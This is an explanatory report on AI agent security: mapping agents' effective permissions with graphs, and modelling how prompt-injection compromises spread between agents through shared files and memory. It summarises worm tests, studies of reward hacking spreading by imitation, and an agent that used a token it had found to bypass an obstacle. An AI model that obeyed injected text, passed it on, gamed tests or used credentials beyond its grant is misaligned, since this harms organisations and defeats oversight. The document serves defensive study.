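The first two rows matter most in combination. A ransomware group spends its first half-hour, or its first 50 days, acquiring access that an organisation gives its agent at installation. An employee already has the access but would need weeks to read 40,000 case files. Neither record contains many cases that combined broad, valid access with machine speed from the start. The bulk copying at Cloudflare is one of the closer cases, but that intruder had already been inside the system for days.

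People can also be misled by what they read, and the HSE attack started when an employee was misled into opening a spreadsheet. The intruder then had to search the network themselves, over eight weeks. A compromised agent can carry out the later steps itself, using its own permissions, while it continues its ordinary work. Raj Koo, DTEX's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* that the riskiest agents have access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An insider-risk programme would not normally assess employees on their exposure to untrusted content, because nearly everyone reads email from strangers.

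Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of employees with sensitive access when they resign, a simple check that has uncovered numerous breaches. Nothing comparable exists for an agent, which has no motive. But looking for a motive would also miss many incidents involving human insiders, because they aren't deliberate. More than half of the incidents in Ponemon's study involved negligence, and errors outnumbered deliberate misuse by more than two to one in Verizon's. The agent at PocketOS, which used a token it had found to get past an obstacle, behaved much like an employee taking a shortcut. The negligent insider is the best available comparison for agents that go wrong without an attacker, and the thief with stolen credentials is the best for compromised agents.

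Agents differ from employees most in that they share the same weaknesses. Suppose that 1,000 employees each have a copy of the same assistant, and an outsider sends them all an email with a 3 per cent chance of misdirecting any one copy. If the copies fail independently, about 30 will go wrong, and almost never more than 50. If they all respond identically, there is a 97 per cent chance that none goes wrong and a 3 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 30 either way, but in the second case the worst outcome is more than 30 times the average. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since each reads the email alongside different text and a model's output varies from run to run. Maersk suffered the same kind of failure when NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of similar machines together. Insider statistics come mostly from people acting separately, so they are of little use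 for estimating this risk.

### Which numbers carry over

The speed figures apply to agents as rough upper limits on the time available to respond. An organisation may have less than 29 minutes before a misdirected agent reaches a second system, because the agent's connectors may already give it access to several. The thefts that began within four or five minutes are a better guide for an agent with a valid token, but CrowdStrike selected those individual cases for their speed, so typical thefts may well be slower.

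Dwell times apply less well to agents. They describe people who were trying to hide, and an agent that makes an honest mistake won't try to, though a mistake with no obvious effect can still go unnoticed. The exact dwell time hardly matters when an agent does bulk harm quickly. The support agent that reads one case file a second would finish all 40,000 in just over 11 hours, long before detection at nine, 14 or 122 days. Dwell time would matter for an agent that forwards each day's new mail to an outsider, because that loss grows for as long as the agent runs.

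The damage at Maersk and the HSE spread through links that let a login on one system work on another, and through administrators' permissions that nobody had mapped. Either could give an agent far more reach than its owner intended. The counts of damaged machines do not carry over to agents at all, because an agent that can read mail and edit customer records cannot encrypt a hospital's servers unless its permissions, or credentials it finds, allow it to. The recovery times are also specific to those attacks, since the HSE's recovery depended on a key from its attacker.

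Ponemon's $747,107 figure is a poor estimate of what an agent's mistake would cost. The negligent incidents it covers include employees leaving devices unsecured or forgetting to install updates, and the costs include investigating human behaviour as well as repairs. Agent errors might also range from ones that cost almost nothing to the disclosure of every customer file. Broader breach-cost studies, such as IBM's, cover more kinds of loss but have similar selection problems.

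The shares of incidents are also not probabilities. Verizon's 12 per cent is the proportion of breaches that involved insiders, not the chance that an insider will cause one, so an organisation with 500 agents cannot multiply such shares by 500 to estimate its risk.

One of Verizon's findings may be the most directly applicable to agents, because it concerns permissions rather than the people or programs that use them. In a set of suppliers' cloud systems, half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions remained unfixed after almost eight months. An agent connected to such a system would have the excess access from its first day, and could use all of it before anyone removed it.

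## How can an organisation work out what an agent can reach?

An organisation can remove only the excess access it knows about, and at the HSE nobody had mapped what the administrators' accounts could reach. A permission graph maps this access. Its nodes are people, agents, groups, tokens, tools, and resources such as files and databases. Its edges are arrows, each showing that one node can act as, read or change another. A computer can follow the edges from an agent to list everything the agent might reach, including things nobody meant it to reach.

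### Drawing the graph and searching it

The organisation's main decision is what to count as access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can bring about on any resource, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also includes services that will act on the agent's behalf. So if an agent has no permission to open a database but can ask a reporting tool to query it, the database is within the agent's reach.

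The organisation first lists its agents and the identity each one uses for each of its connectors. It then adds the groups each identity belongs to, including nested groups, and the permissions on each resource. In the resulting graph, "can act as" edges lead from an agent to its token, from a member to a group, and from a token to a tool that runs with the tool's own permissions. "Can read" and "can change" edges mostly lead to resources, some of which lead further, such as a file that contains a token.

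The search itself is short:

1. Put the agent on a list.
2. Take the next node on the list and look at every edge that leaves it.
3. Add each node those edges lead to, unless it is already there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no node on the list remains to be examined.

The finished list is R(a), the set of nodes reachable from agent a. The search examines each node and each edge at most once, so it is practical even with millions of edges.

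To compare agents, the organisation gives every node v a sensitivity weight s(v) and adds up the weights of everything reachable:

W(a) = Σ s(v), for all nodes v in R(a)

Accounts, groups and tools can have a weight of zero, since they matter only for what they lead to.

Suppose the support agent has a token of its own for customer work. The IT team has also let it use a shared service account, so that it can file documents. The same account produces monthly finance reports, so it belongs to the finance group. The graph has ten nodes and ten edges:

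| From | Edge | To | Weight of destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | can act as | Support token | 0 |
| Support agent | can act as | Shared service account | 0 |
| Support token | can read | Help articles | 1 |
| Support token | can read | Case files | 8 |
| Support token | can act as | Refund tool | 0 |
| Refund tool | can change | Customer balances | 5 |
| Shared service account | can read | Case files | 8 |
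| Shared service account | can act as | Finance group | 0 |
| Finance group | can change | Invoices | 6 |
| Finance group | can read | Payroll | 10 |

The agent reaches all five resources, and each counts once, so W(a) = 1 + 8 + 5 + 6 + 10 = 30. The effect of removing an edge depends on the rest of the graph:

| Edge removed | Resources still reachable | W(a) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five | 30 |
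| Support token to case files | All five | 30 |
| Support agent to shared service account | Help articles, case files, customer balances | 14 |
| Both of these | Help articles, customer balances | 6 |

Removing the support token's access to the case files does not by itself reduce what the agent can reach, because the agent can still read them through the shared account. A reviewer who checked only the token would wrongly record an improvement.

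The weights are judgements, and W(a) also depends on how finely the organisation divides its resources. If each of 40,000 case files were a separate node with a weight of 8, W(a) would exceed 320,000 and payroll would barely affect the total. W(a) is therefore useful for comparing agents or changes on one graph, but not for comparing two companies. A sum can also hide one very serious item among many small ones, so an organisation could report the weight of the heaviest reachable node alongside W(a). In the example, that weight falls from 10 to 8 when the agent loses the shared account.

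The simple search also treats all edges alike, so it would list a token stored in a file that the agent can overwrite but cannot read. A more careful version would track the kind of access at each step.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses weights differently, giving each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and each agent a budget. It defines the maximum blast radius as the set of reachable resources whose weight fits within the agent's unspent budget. If an agent with a budget of 0.8 has spent 0.3, a payroll database with a weight of 0.6 drops out of the set. The set shrinks as the agent works, whereas W(a) stays the same until somebody changes the graph. But the budget limits what the agent can reach only if the infrastructure checks it before every action.

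### Why granted and effective permissions differ

Granted permissions are those assigned to an identity, and an administrator can usually look them up. Effective permissions are what the identity can do in practice, which may be less or much more.

An agent working for a signed-in user can often reach less than its own permissions would allow. In Microsoft's systems, an application with "delegated" permissions can do only what both its own permissions and the user's allow, according to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*. For example, an application with delegated permission to update every profile in the company still can't update a colleague's profile for an ordinary employee. "Application" permissions have no such limit, so an application that holds them can use any data they cover, whoever is asking.

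An agent that inherits a user's rights can also reach everything that colleagues have shared too widely with that user. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, traces most oversharing inside companies to settings rather than bad intent, such as sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", and files whose permissions don't match their site's. Microsoft's guidance on its SharePoint file system adds that some employees prefer to share with large groups, and that Copilot may use files the user did not know they could open. An employee might never come across a badly shared salary spreadsheet, but an assistant that searches every file the employee can open could find it in response to an innocent question.

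Group membership hides access in a similar way, because belonging to one group can make someone a member of others. Minasyan describes a SharePoint report that shows how many people can open a site, counting each person once however many groups they belong to. An organisation can get the same answer from a permission graph by starting at the site and following the edges backwards.

Some agents use the rights of the person who built them. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) gives the example of an agent made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The agent can log in to a connected service with its maker's credentials, so an employee who has no access to that service can still get data from it by asking the agent. If the maker has also turned off user login, anyone with the link can do the same. Each setting may look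 reasonable to the team that reviews it, and the problem appears only when someone considers the settings together.

Agents that share an account can each do everything the account can, including things that only one of them needs to do. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43 per cent of organisations relied on shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31 per cent had agents that sometimes worked under a person's identity, according to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026). Aembit, which sells access controls for software, commissioned the survey. Shared accounts also make incidents harder to investigate, because the log shows the account but not which agent used it.

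Even an agent with its own token may have far more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. With an older type of GitHub token, it would have about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. They also cite a vendor's analysis in which identities in cloud systems used only 1 per cent of their permissions. A log of an agent's past actions is therefore a poor guide to what it could do.

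An organisation usually has to calculate an agent's effective access, because no system stores it as a list. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read-only access to a company's live Amazon cloud environment and set them 28 tasks, such as finding which roles could read its stored files. In one task, Claude Code sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 storage containers and reported that none of the containers had an access policy. In fact, 65 had a policy that granted read access to any identity. Even a random sample of 40 would have missed all 65 about 59 per cent of the time.

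Goldberg and colleagues compared the two agents with their employer's product, which organises the data into a graph before anyone asks a question. The product reported 55 per cent of the findings, weighted by importance, against 34 per cent for Claude Code and 28 per cent for Codex. The researchers have an interest in that result. The total includes only findings that at least one of the three systems reported, so all three probably missed more than these figures suggest. An organisation should be wary when any system answers "none" without reporting how much it checked.

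### Finding the edges that matter most

In a large organisation, the list of reachable nodes may be too long to act on, so administrators need a short list of edges to remove. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes a system that produces such a list for what it calls identity snowball attacks. In these attacks, a form of lateral movement, the attacker steals the logins found on each machine and uses them to get into others.

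Dunagan and colleagues built a graph from 8.5 days of login records from March 2007 and the permissions of a single large organisation. The graph had 351,919 nodes (machines, accounts and security groups) and about 4.5 million edges, more than 80 per cent of which were group memberships. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login. From 981 of these, an intruder could have compromised more than 1,000 other machines.

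That count rests on the pessimistic assumption that people who have logged in to a machine will do so again. Dunagan and colleagues also made very optimistic assumptions, that the stored login disappears immediately after use and that no login recurs outside the period they observed. Even then, an intruder starting from a typical machine could have compromised over 700 others within a day.

Heat-ray looks for a sparse cut, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. It favours edges that lie on many of the shortest paths between machines, since an attack could spread most through those. But people need some of these edges for their work, so an administrator accepts or rejects each proposed removal. A machine-learning program then uses the answers to estimate which other edges the organisation could do without, and Heat-ray uses these estimates in the next round.

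The first round cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453, with nine changes to groups' administrative rights and 69 to automated scripts. After ten rounds it was 41, a reduction of 96 per cent. Dunagan and colleagues also tried some simpler rules on the same graph:

| Method | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that still led to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
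| Restrict each powerful account to one machine | Over 775 |
| Remove administrative rights from the groups with the most members and machines | Over 500 |
| Both rules together | Over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The simple rules did worse because they looked only at how many edges a node had. A group with thousands of members may matter little if intruders can reach the same machines another way, just as removing the support token's access to the case files made no difference in the small example.

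Heat-ray made 9,000 proposals in the ten rounds, and Dunagan and colleagues judged 1,745 of them practical. They applied guidelines based on their work with the organisation's administrators, so a real administrator might have accepted fewer. The whole exercise took less than three hours, though carrying out the changes would have taken longer. They calculated the 96 per cent from the graph after deleting edges, and did not measure whether actual intrusions spread less.

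A few changes achieved so much in the 2007 data because most accounts had few connections and a small number had very many. The pattern is probably similar for agents, with shared service accounts and widely used connectors likely to be the ones with very many connections. An agent that holds many people's tokens also resembles a machine where many people are signed in, because whoever controls it can use all of their access.

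In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack on a large company's internal network. SpecterOps (2025), a security company, has since described one by a criminal group called Storm-0501, which repeatedly stole credentials until it had administrator control of the victim's network. The group then moved into the victim's cloud systems, and the intrusion ended in ransomware.

BloodHound, a widely known tool from SpecterOps, puts the same idea into practice. It graphs Active Directory and Entra ID, Microsoft's directories of accounts and permissions, and both defenders and attackers use it, according to SpecterOps' *Introduction to BloodHound*. In July 2025 SpecterOps let users add permissions from other systems, starting with GitHub, Snowflake, 1Password and Microsoft's SQL Server, as *BloodHound Community Edition v8 Launches with OpenGraph* (2025) explains. This matters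 for agents because their connectors often link one company's software to another's.

The extension that Shamir announced in July 2026 adds agents to the commercial version. An "acts as" edge links an agent to the identity it uses, and other edges link the agent to the automated workflows it can start. The extension also includes blueprints, which are Entra templates for creating agent identities. An intruder who controls a blueprint may be able to use every identity made from it.

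Shamir's team draws an "acts as" edge only when it can confirm that the agent uses someone else's credentials, and leaves out several other relationships that it cannot yet collect reliably. This saves administrators from chasing paths that don't exist, but it also makes a missing edge weak evidence of safety. To estimate the worst case, an organisation could include doubtful edges, label them, and calculate W(a) with and without them.

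### One graph for authority and one for content

A permission graph shows what the support agent can do, but not who can influence it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping two graphs. The authority graph records who has which rights and who passed them on. The content graph records where text came from and where it can go. This text includes employees' instructions, retrieved documents, agents' memories and tool output.

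In the support example, the authority graph has no path from a customer to the customer balances. The content graph has a path from the customer to a complaint, then to a case file, then to the agent. Because the agent is in both graphs, joining them at the agent reveals a route from the customer to the balances. An organisation can search the content graph backwards from an agent to list everyone whose text can reach it, and search the authority graph forwards from the agent to list what that text might affect.

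Surapani and colleagues want systems to check both graphs whenever an agent calls a tool. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The authority graph alone might allow this, since the finance agent has the right to make payments. The content graph would show that the request came from an outside email whose sender had no right to order a payment.

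The check is harder to apply than the example implies. A model does not separate instructions from data, so nobody can reliably tell whether an employee's request or a stranger's email led it to make a call. The cautious solution is to assume that everything the agent has read may have influenced it. Parkinson and colleagues do this in their own design, where a session that has included untrusted text stays marked until the system discards the agent's working text, even if the agent has since lost access to the source. But a support agent reads strangers' messages all day, so nearly every refund would be marked. The two-graph proposal comes from a literature review rather than an experiment, and it is still unknown how much ordinary work it would interrupt.

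Content can also connect agents that have no permissions over each other. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws a possible link from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's reach then includes every action available to the agents it links to, directly or through other agents. In Parisel's worked example, one agent can write to a queue that a second agent reads. The second agent can also read the manifest for a software release, so the first agent's reach includes reading the manifest.

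If every such link counted, most agents in a busy workspace might appear to reach most others, so Parisel keeps only links whose score meets a threshold. A link's score is the highest score among the pairs of resources that its two agents can use. The score for a pair depends on how far apart the two resources are in the company's structure. If the smallest unit containing both is D levels below the top, the score is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2.

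In the example, finance and engineering meet one level below the top, which gives 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. Two resources within the finance controls team meet three levels below the top, which gives 1.75 × 1/128, or about 0.014. Parisel sets the threshold at the first figure, so the graph leaves out the second link, although it is real and carries decisions about releases. The threshold focuses the analysis on links between departments but ignores some harm that could happen within one.

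### What the method misses

A graph built from account directories leaves out tokens that somebody has copied into a file, like the one the agent at PocketOS found. An organisation can scan its files for tokens and add an edge from each file to any token it contains. It will still miss tokens in places it doesn't scan or in formats the scanner doesn't recognise.

The graph may also omit whole agents. In a survey the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published in April, 82 per cent of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. In another of its surveys, only 21 per cent of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome approval rules encourage employees to set up agents in secret, so easy registration may make the graph more accurate than strict registration would.

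People who act on an agent's advice, as an employee did at Meta, are harder to include. The organisation could add an edge from the agent to everyone who reads its posts, but the search would follow all those readers' permissions, and W(a) would approach the total for the whole company. It may be more useful to add edges only for the few employees who regularly carry out the agent's suggestions and have powerful access.

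W(a) can also understate how sensitive data is when combined. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can see someone's calendar, location, email and contacts, and can infer relationships that none of these reveals alone. Adding the four weights doesn't capture this. The organisation could add a node for the combination, with its own weight, but only if someone has thought of that combination beforehand.

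The graph also contains no probabilities, so two agents may have the same W(a) even though one reads only internal notes and the other reads email from strangers. The steps in a path differ in difficulty, so we can't assume that each has an even chance and that a three-step path would succeed one time in eight. In the worked example, the shared account already has the finance group's rights, so an agent using the account gets them without doing anything more. Multiplying the steps' probabilities would also be wrong if the same injected text influences all of them, because they would not be independent. Parisel therefore treats reachability as a worst-case screen, which doesn't show that an agent would ever follow a given path.

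## Can a compromise pass from one agent to others through shared content?

A content graph shows which agents could influence one another, but not how far a compromise would travel. In tests, compromises have spread through ordinary documents to up to eight agents in a row. Whether a compromise keeps spreading depends on how many agents read what an affected agent writes and how often reading it affects them.

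### The path and the reproduction number

Suppose a support agent reads a complaint that contains a prompt injection and copies part of it into a case summary. A billing agent reads the summary, saves a note in its memory, and a week later repeats the text in a report that other agents read. Neither agent has permissions over the other, and they never message each other. The chain continues only if each agent reads the text, keeps it and writes it somewhere another agent will look. A person can also be a link in the chain, like the employee at Meta who followed an agent's forum post.

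Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents it is:

R = n × p

Here n is the number of other agents exposed to one affected agent's content, and p is the chance that each of them becomes affected. An agent counts as affected only if it then writes the content where others may read it.

Suppose an affected agent adds the text to a handover document. Four new agents read the document each day, it stays in use for five days, and each reader has a 10 per cent chance of becoming affected. The document then exposes 20 agents, and R is 2. An organisation can lower R through any of the three quantities:

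| Change | Agents exposed (n) | Chance for each (p) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 a day × 5 days = 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| One new reader a day | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Readers accept the text less often | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4% | 0.8 |
| Staff delete the document after two days | 4 × 2 = 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| All three quantities halved | 2 × 2.5 = 5 | 5% | 0.25 |

If each affected agent passes the text on to an average of 2 others (R = 2), the first agent leads to 2 more, then 4, 8 and 16, until few agents are left to reach. If R is 0.8, each round is on average smaller than the last, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five agents including the first. An R below 1 therefore limits an outbreak but doesn't prevent it, and five affected agents may be serious if one can make payments.

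Even when R is above 1, an outbreak may not happen, because the first few readers may all resist. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade in financial markets, includes a calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed injected instructions 10.7 per cent of the time in one benchmark. At that rate, R passes 1 when ten agents read each message. With 20 readers, one affected agent has an 85 per cent chance of starting an outbreak. The same model gives a chance of only about 14 per cent with ten readers.

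With newer models, it takes more readers for R to reach 1. At the 2.0 per cent attack success rate that Gray Swan measured for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, it would take 50. The true threshold is probably higher, since an agent may follow an injected instruction without passing it on, but a company-wide channel could easily have more than 50 agents as readers. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that R depends on the deployment and that single-step benchmarks don't measure it directly.

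An organisation that measured R separately for each team could also miss an outbreak. Suppose each affected agent in support or engineering passes the text on to an average of 0.5 agents in its own team and 0.6 in the other. The text would die out within either team alone, but each affected agent causes 1.1 new cases in total, so it spreads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar case with two classes of agents, in which the combined R is 1.092. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381.

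### How far compromises spread in tests

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of single-step trials. It tested OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, with five language models. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the attacker's instructions in its own settings, acted on them after a restart and then passed them on. Of 2,250 trials, 63 per cent succeeded, ranging from 40 per cent for the most resistant model to 84 per cent for the least resistant. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and the average success rate on the first attempt was about 46 per cent.

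Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains for up to five steps. Chains reached 3.0 to 4.8 agents on average, depending on the route. They were shortest where each agent had to write out the instructions itself, because the wording grew vaguer each time.

From these results Zhang and colleagues calculate an R of 2.0 to 4.2, assuming that each agent meets five others in every cycle of interaction. With one contact per cycle, the same success rates would give an R of 0.40 to 0.84. Their R is the number of new cases per cycle, so an agent that stays affected for several cycles would cause more cases in total.

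*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a test in which contact between agents was part of the simulation. Each simulated employee had an assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants could not message one another. They only read and wrote the files that their users exchanged. The researchers put one compromised file into each of 36 simulated workflows with 3 to 12 assistants. They then ran larger simulations with 30 assistants and three compromised files, and counted how many others each affected assistant went on to affect:

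| Model | Assistants affected, small workflows | Runs that reached four assistants in a row | Chance that reading an affected file affected the reader | Early R, 30 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% | 1.6 |

These values of R are better evidence than the 2.0 to 4.2 range because they come from counted transmissions. They are still rough, since each rests on 19 to 30 early cases, and one assistant that affected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi-K2.6. In every model's runs, R later fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out.

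Limited exposure slowed the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. An assistant that read an affected file usually became affected, but only 18 to 55 per cent of reads by unaffected assistants were of such files. The number of affected assistants therefore grew by about one every two time steps, rather than doubling. Exposure could be much faster in a workspace where agents read and write without waiting for their users.

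Transmission was also uneven. About 53 per cent of affected assistants passed the compromise to no others, while the 20 per cent that spread it most caused 69 per cent of transmissions. In one run, a single file kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through others, to 22 of the 30 cases. In another, the first assistant to read a compromised file resisted it, but the file stayed in circulation and affected three later readers.

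A compromise tends to spread less often when the text carrying it asks for something harmful. GPT-5.6 Luna passed the compromise to a second assistant in 57 per cent of runs when the goals were mostly harmless, such as a false preference for a soft drink, and in 33 per cent when the goals weakened security. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful ideas also generally spread less well than benign ones in a simulated team of six coding agents. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the harmful idea completely, while Gemini 3 Flash adopted it.

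Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested chains of up to ten steps in which agents met briefly and then lost their working text. Some ideas kept spreading while their content changed. One began as a claim about American dominance and ended as a note about the type of computer the agents ran on. A search for the original wording would miss such later versions, though they may also have lost the harmful part.

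### One source that reaches many agents

A compromise can affect many agents without passing between them. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that depend on a shared component, such as a testing service, controlled by another team. When the component was malicious, agents took a harmful action in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8 per cent). The rate was lower for two commercial products, Codex (61.3 per cent) and Claude Code (58.7 per cent). They also showed that one malicious component could affect several agents working independently.

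If ten agents use the same compromised component and each has a 95 per cent chance of being misdirected, nine or ten will usually go wrong. That number measures breadth of exposure. If none of the agents writes the malicious instructions anywhere that another agent reads, R, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises, is zero. Repairing the component then prevents new cases, although staff still have to undo what the affected agents did. If the agents do pass the instructions on, repairing the original source is not enough, because other agents are by then producing copies.

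A shared component can compromise many agents at once, and those agents can then pass the compromise to others. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues had a compromised agent leave the instructions in a file, and a newly started agent that read the file was also affected.

Fu and colleagues' results also show why p is hard to estimate. They gave the same model the same text at different points in its work, and the success rate ranged from 8.9 to 93.3 per cent. A value of p measured with emails may therefore be a poor estimate for error messages or meeting notes.

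### Spread without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another when no outsider is involved. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is checked. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were told not to write code aimed at the test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

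Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 others to submit honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later.

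Copying may not explain the whole gap between 44 and 2 per cent, since Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours at random. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail the test. But smaller experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw also suggest that agents copy cheating. Adding one cheat marked "accepted" to the shared record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent.

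Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. A rejected entry still shows later agents a method that works. Deleting the entry might help more, though Vaid did not test this.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, it made little difference whether the previous agent had seen a cheat. If it had, 39 per cent of the new agents cheated, compared with 32 per cent if it had seen an empty record. The equivalent in a shared workspace might be an agent that skips a required check because the file shows that other agents skipped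 it and nobody objected.

### Which controls lower R

Written warnings reduce p by widely varying amounts. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. In Vaid's networks, cheating after three rounds was 12 per cent with warnings from honest agents and 30 per cent without them. The strictest of the three increasingly specific sets of safety rules that Zhang and colleagues tried lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. At five contacts per cycle, 37 per cent still gives an R of about 1.9. The rules failed partly because the agent read them in the same file as the attacker's instructions and gave both equal weight.

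Blocking an agent's harmful actions may not stop it from spreading the instructions behind them. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands that agents could run, none of the attacks' commands ran. But the agents still saved the instructions in 75 per cent of trials and passed them on in 70 per cent, close to the rates without the restriction. An organisation that checked only for damage would have thought these agents were safe, even though they were exposing agents with wider permissions to the instructions.

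A sandbox, a temporary container that discards an agent's changes when the session ends, did stop the spread. It cut successes to zero because the instructions could not survive in the agent's settings. None of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues examined enabled it. A workspace agent needs to make lasting changes to documents and records, so an organisation could not discard everything the agent writes. It could discard only the changes to the agent's settings, but a compromise could still spread through shared documents.

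Saved content can also cause harm long after the original message arrives. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three agent programs in which text from a message could sit in a file until a scheduled task read it back, so the harm could start without anyone triggering it. Attacks in these tests spread from one program to another over three steps, so using several suppliers' agents is not a complete defence.

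Zha and Wang propose a defence that acts on the sequence of events. The system labels anything an agent saves after being influenced by outside text. If the agent later reads labelled content, the system blocks the read or bars the agent from high-risk actions. It also locks the settings files and keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory. Zha and Wang prove that no compromise can persist and spread under these rules, and report that the defence blocked every chain they had demonstrated without stopping ordinary work. The proof assumes that the system correctly labels all content saved under outside influence. As with Parkinson and colleagues' marked sessions, a support agent might also spend most of its time with reduced powers.

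A less demanding check is to screen what agents save to memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a ready-made classifier, which flagged all 104 affected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones. It also flagged all 24 memories containing legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm totals before ordering. Asking instead whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user cut these false alarms to four. The original check caught only one of five false statements that contained no instruction, but such statements cannot tell the next agent to copy them.

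### How quickly and how widely containment must act

In Zhang and colleagues' model, affected agents stay affected until somebody cleans them. With an R of 2 per cycle, each one affects two more, so the total at first triples every cycle, from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and then 81. If a cycle lasts an hour, a team that responds after four hours faces 81 affected agents, compared with 9 after two hours.

Zhang and colleagues also projected how an outbreak would spread among 40,000 agents if operators cleaned a fixed share of the affected ones every cycle. The outbreak settled at about 95 to 97 per cent of agents affected when operators cleaned 5 per cent per cycle, and at 37 to 58 per cent when they cleaned 50 per cent. By the same equations, cleaning alone would end the outbreak only if operators cleaned more than two thirds of affected agents per cycle for the most resistant model, and about 81 per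 cent for the least resistant.

The projection is pessimistic in assuming that a cleaned agent is immediately as vulnerable as before. Staff who also removed the source text would do better than projected. Resetting agents' memories but leaving affected files in place would give results closer to the projection, since the next file an agent reads could compromise it again.

Protecting agents beforehand requires less speed, but it has to cover many of them. If a share f of agents can neither accept nor pass on the text, R falls to R × (1 − f), which is below 1 when f is greater than 1 − 1/R. For the measured R values of 1.3 to 2.1, that means protecting between about a quarter and a half of all agents. The formula assumes the organisation picks them at random. It should need to protect fewer if it starts with the agents whose files have the most readers, because a fifth of affected assistants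 caused most of the transmissions.

### From tests to real workspaces

Several features of the tests probably made spread easier than it would be in a real workplace. Every assistant in a simulated workflow used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attacker's text to that model. The main *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests also relied on assistants being free to send files to an outside server. In a smaller test without an outside server, agents that had stored the attacker's text left it out of 32 per cent of the files they wrote at the first step and about 65 per cent at the second. Zhang and colleagues point out that real channels carry many other messages, and that a person might notice an odd request to change an agent's settings.

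Other differences could make a compromise spread further in a company than in the tests. A company document may stay in use for years and have hundreds of readers, whereas the longest simulations had 30 assistants and 60 time steps. Many organisations also give all their staff the same assistant, as the tests did. Even within one study, the share of assistants affected ranged from none to all in workflows of similar intensity for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. An organisation can estimate n from its access logs, but it would have to measure p by testing its own agents and content.

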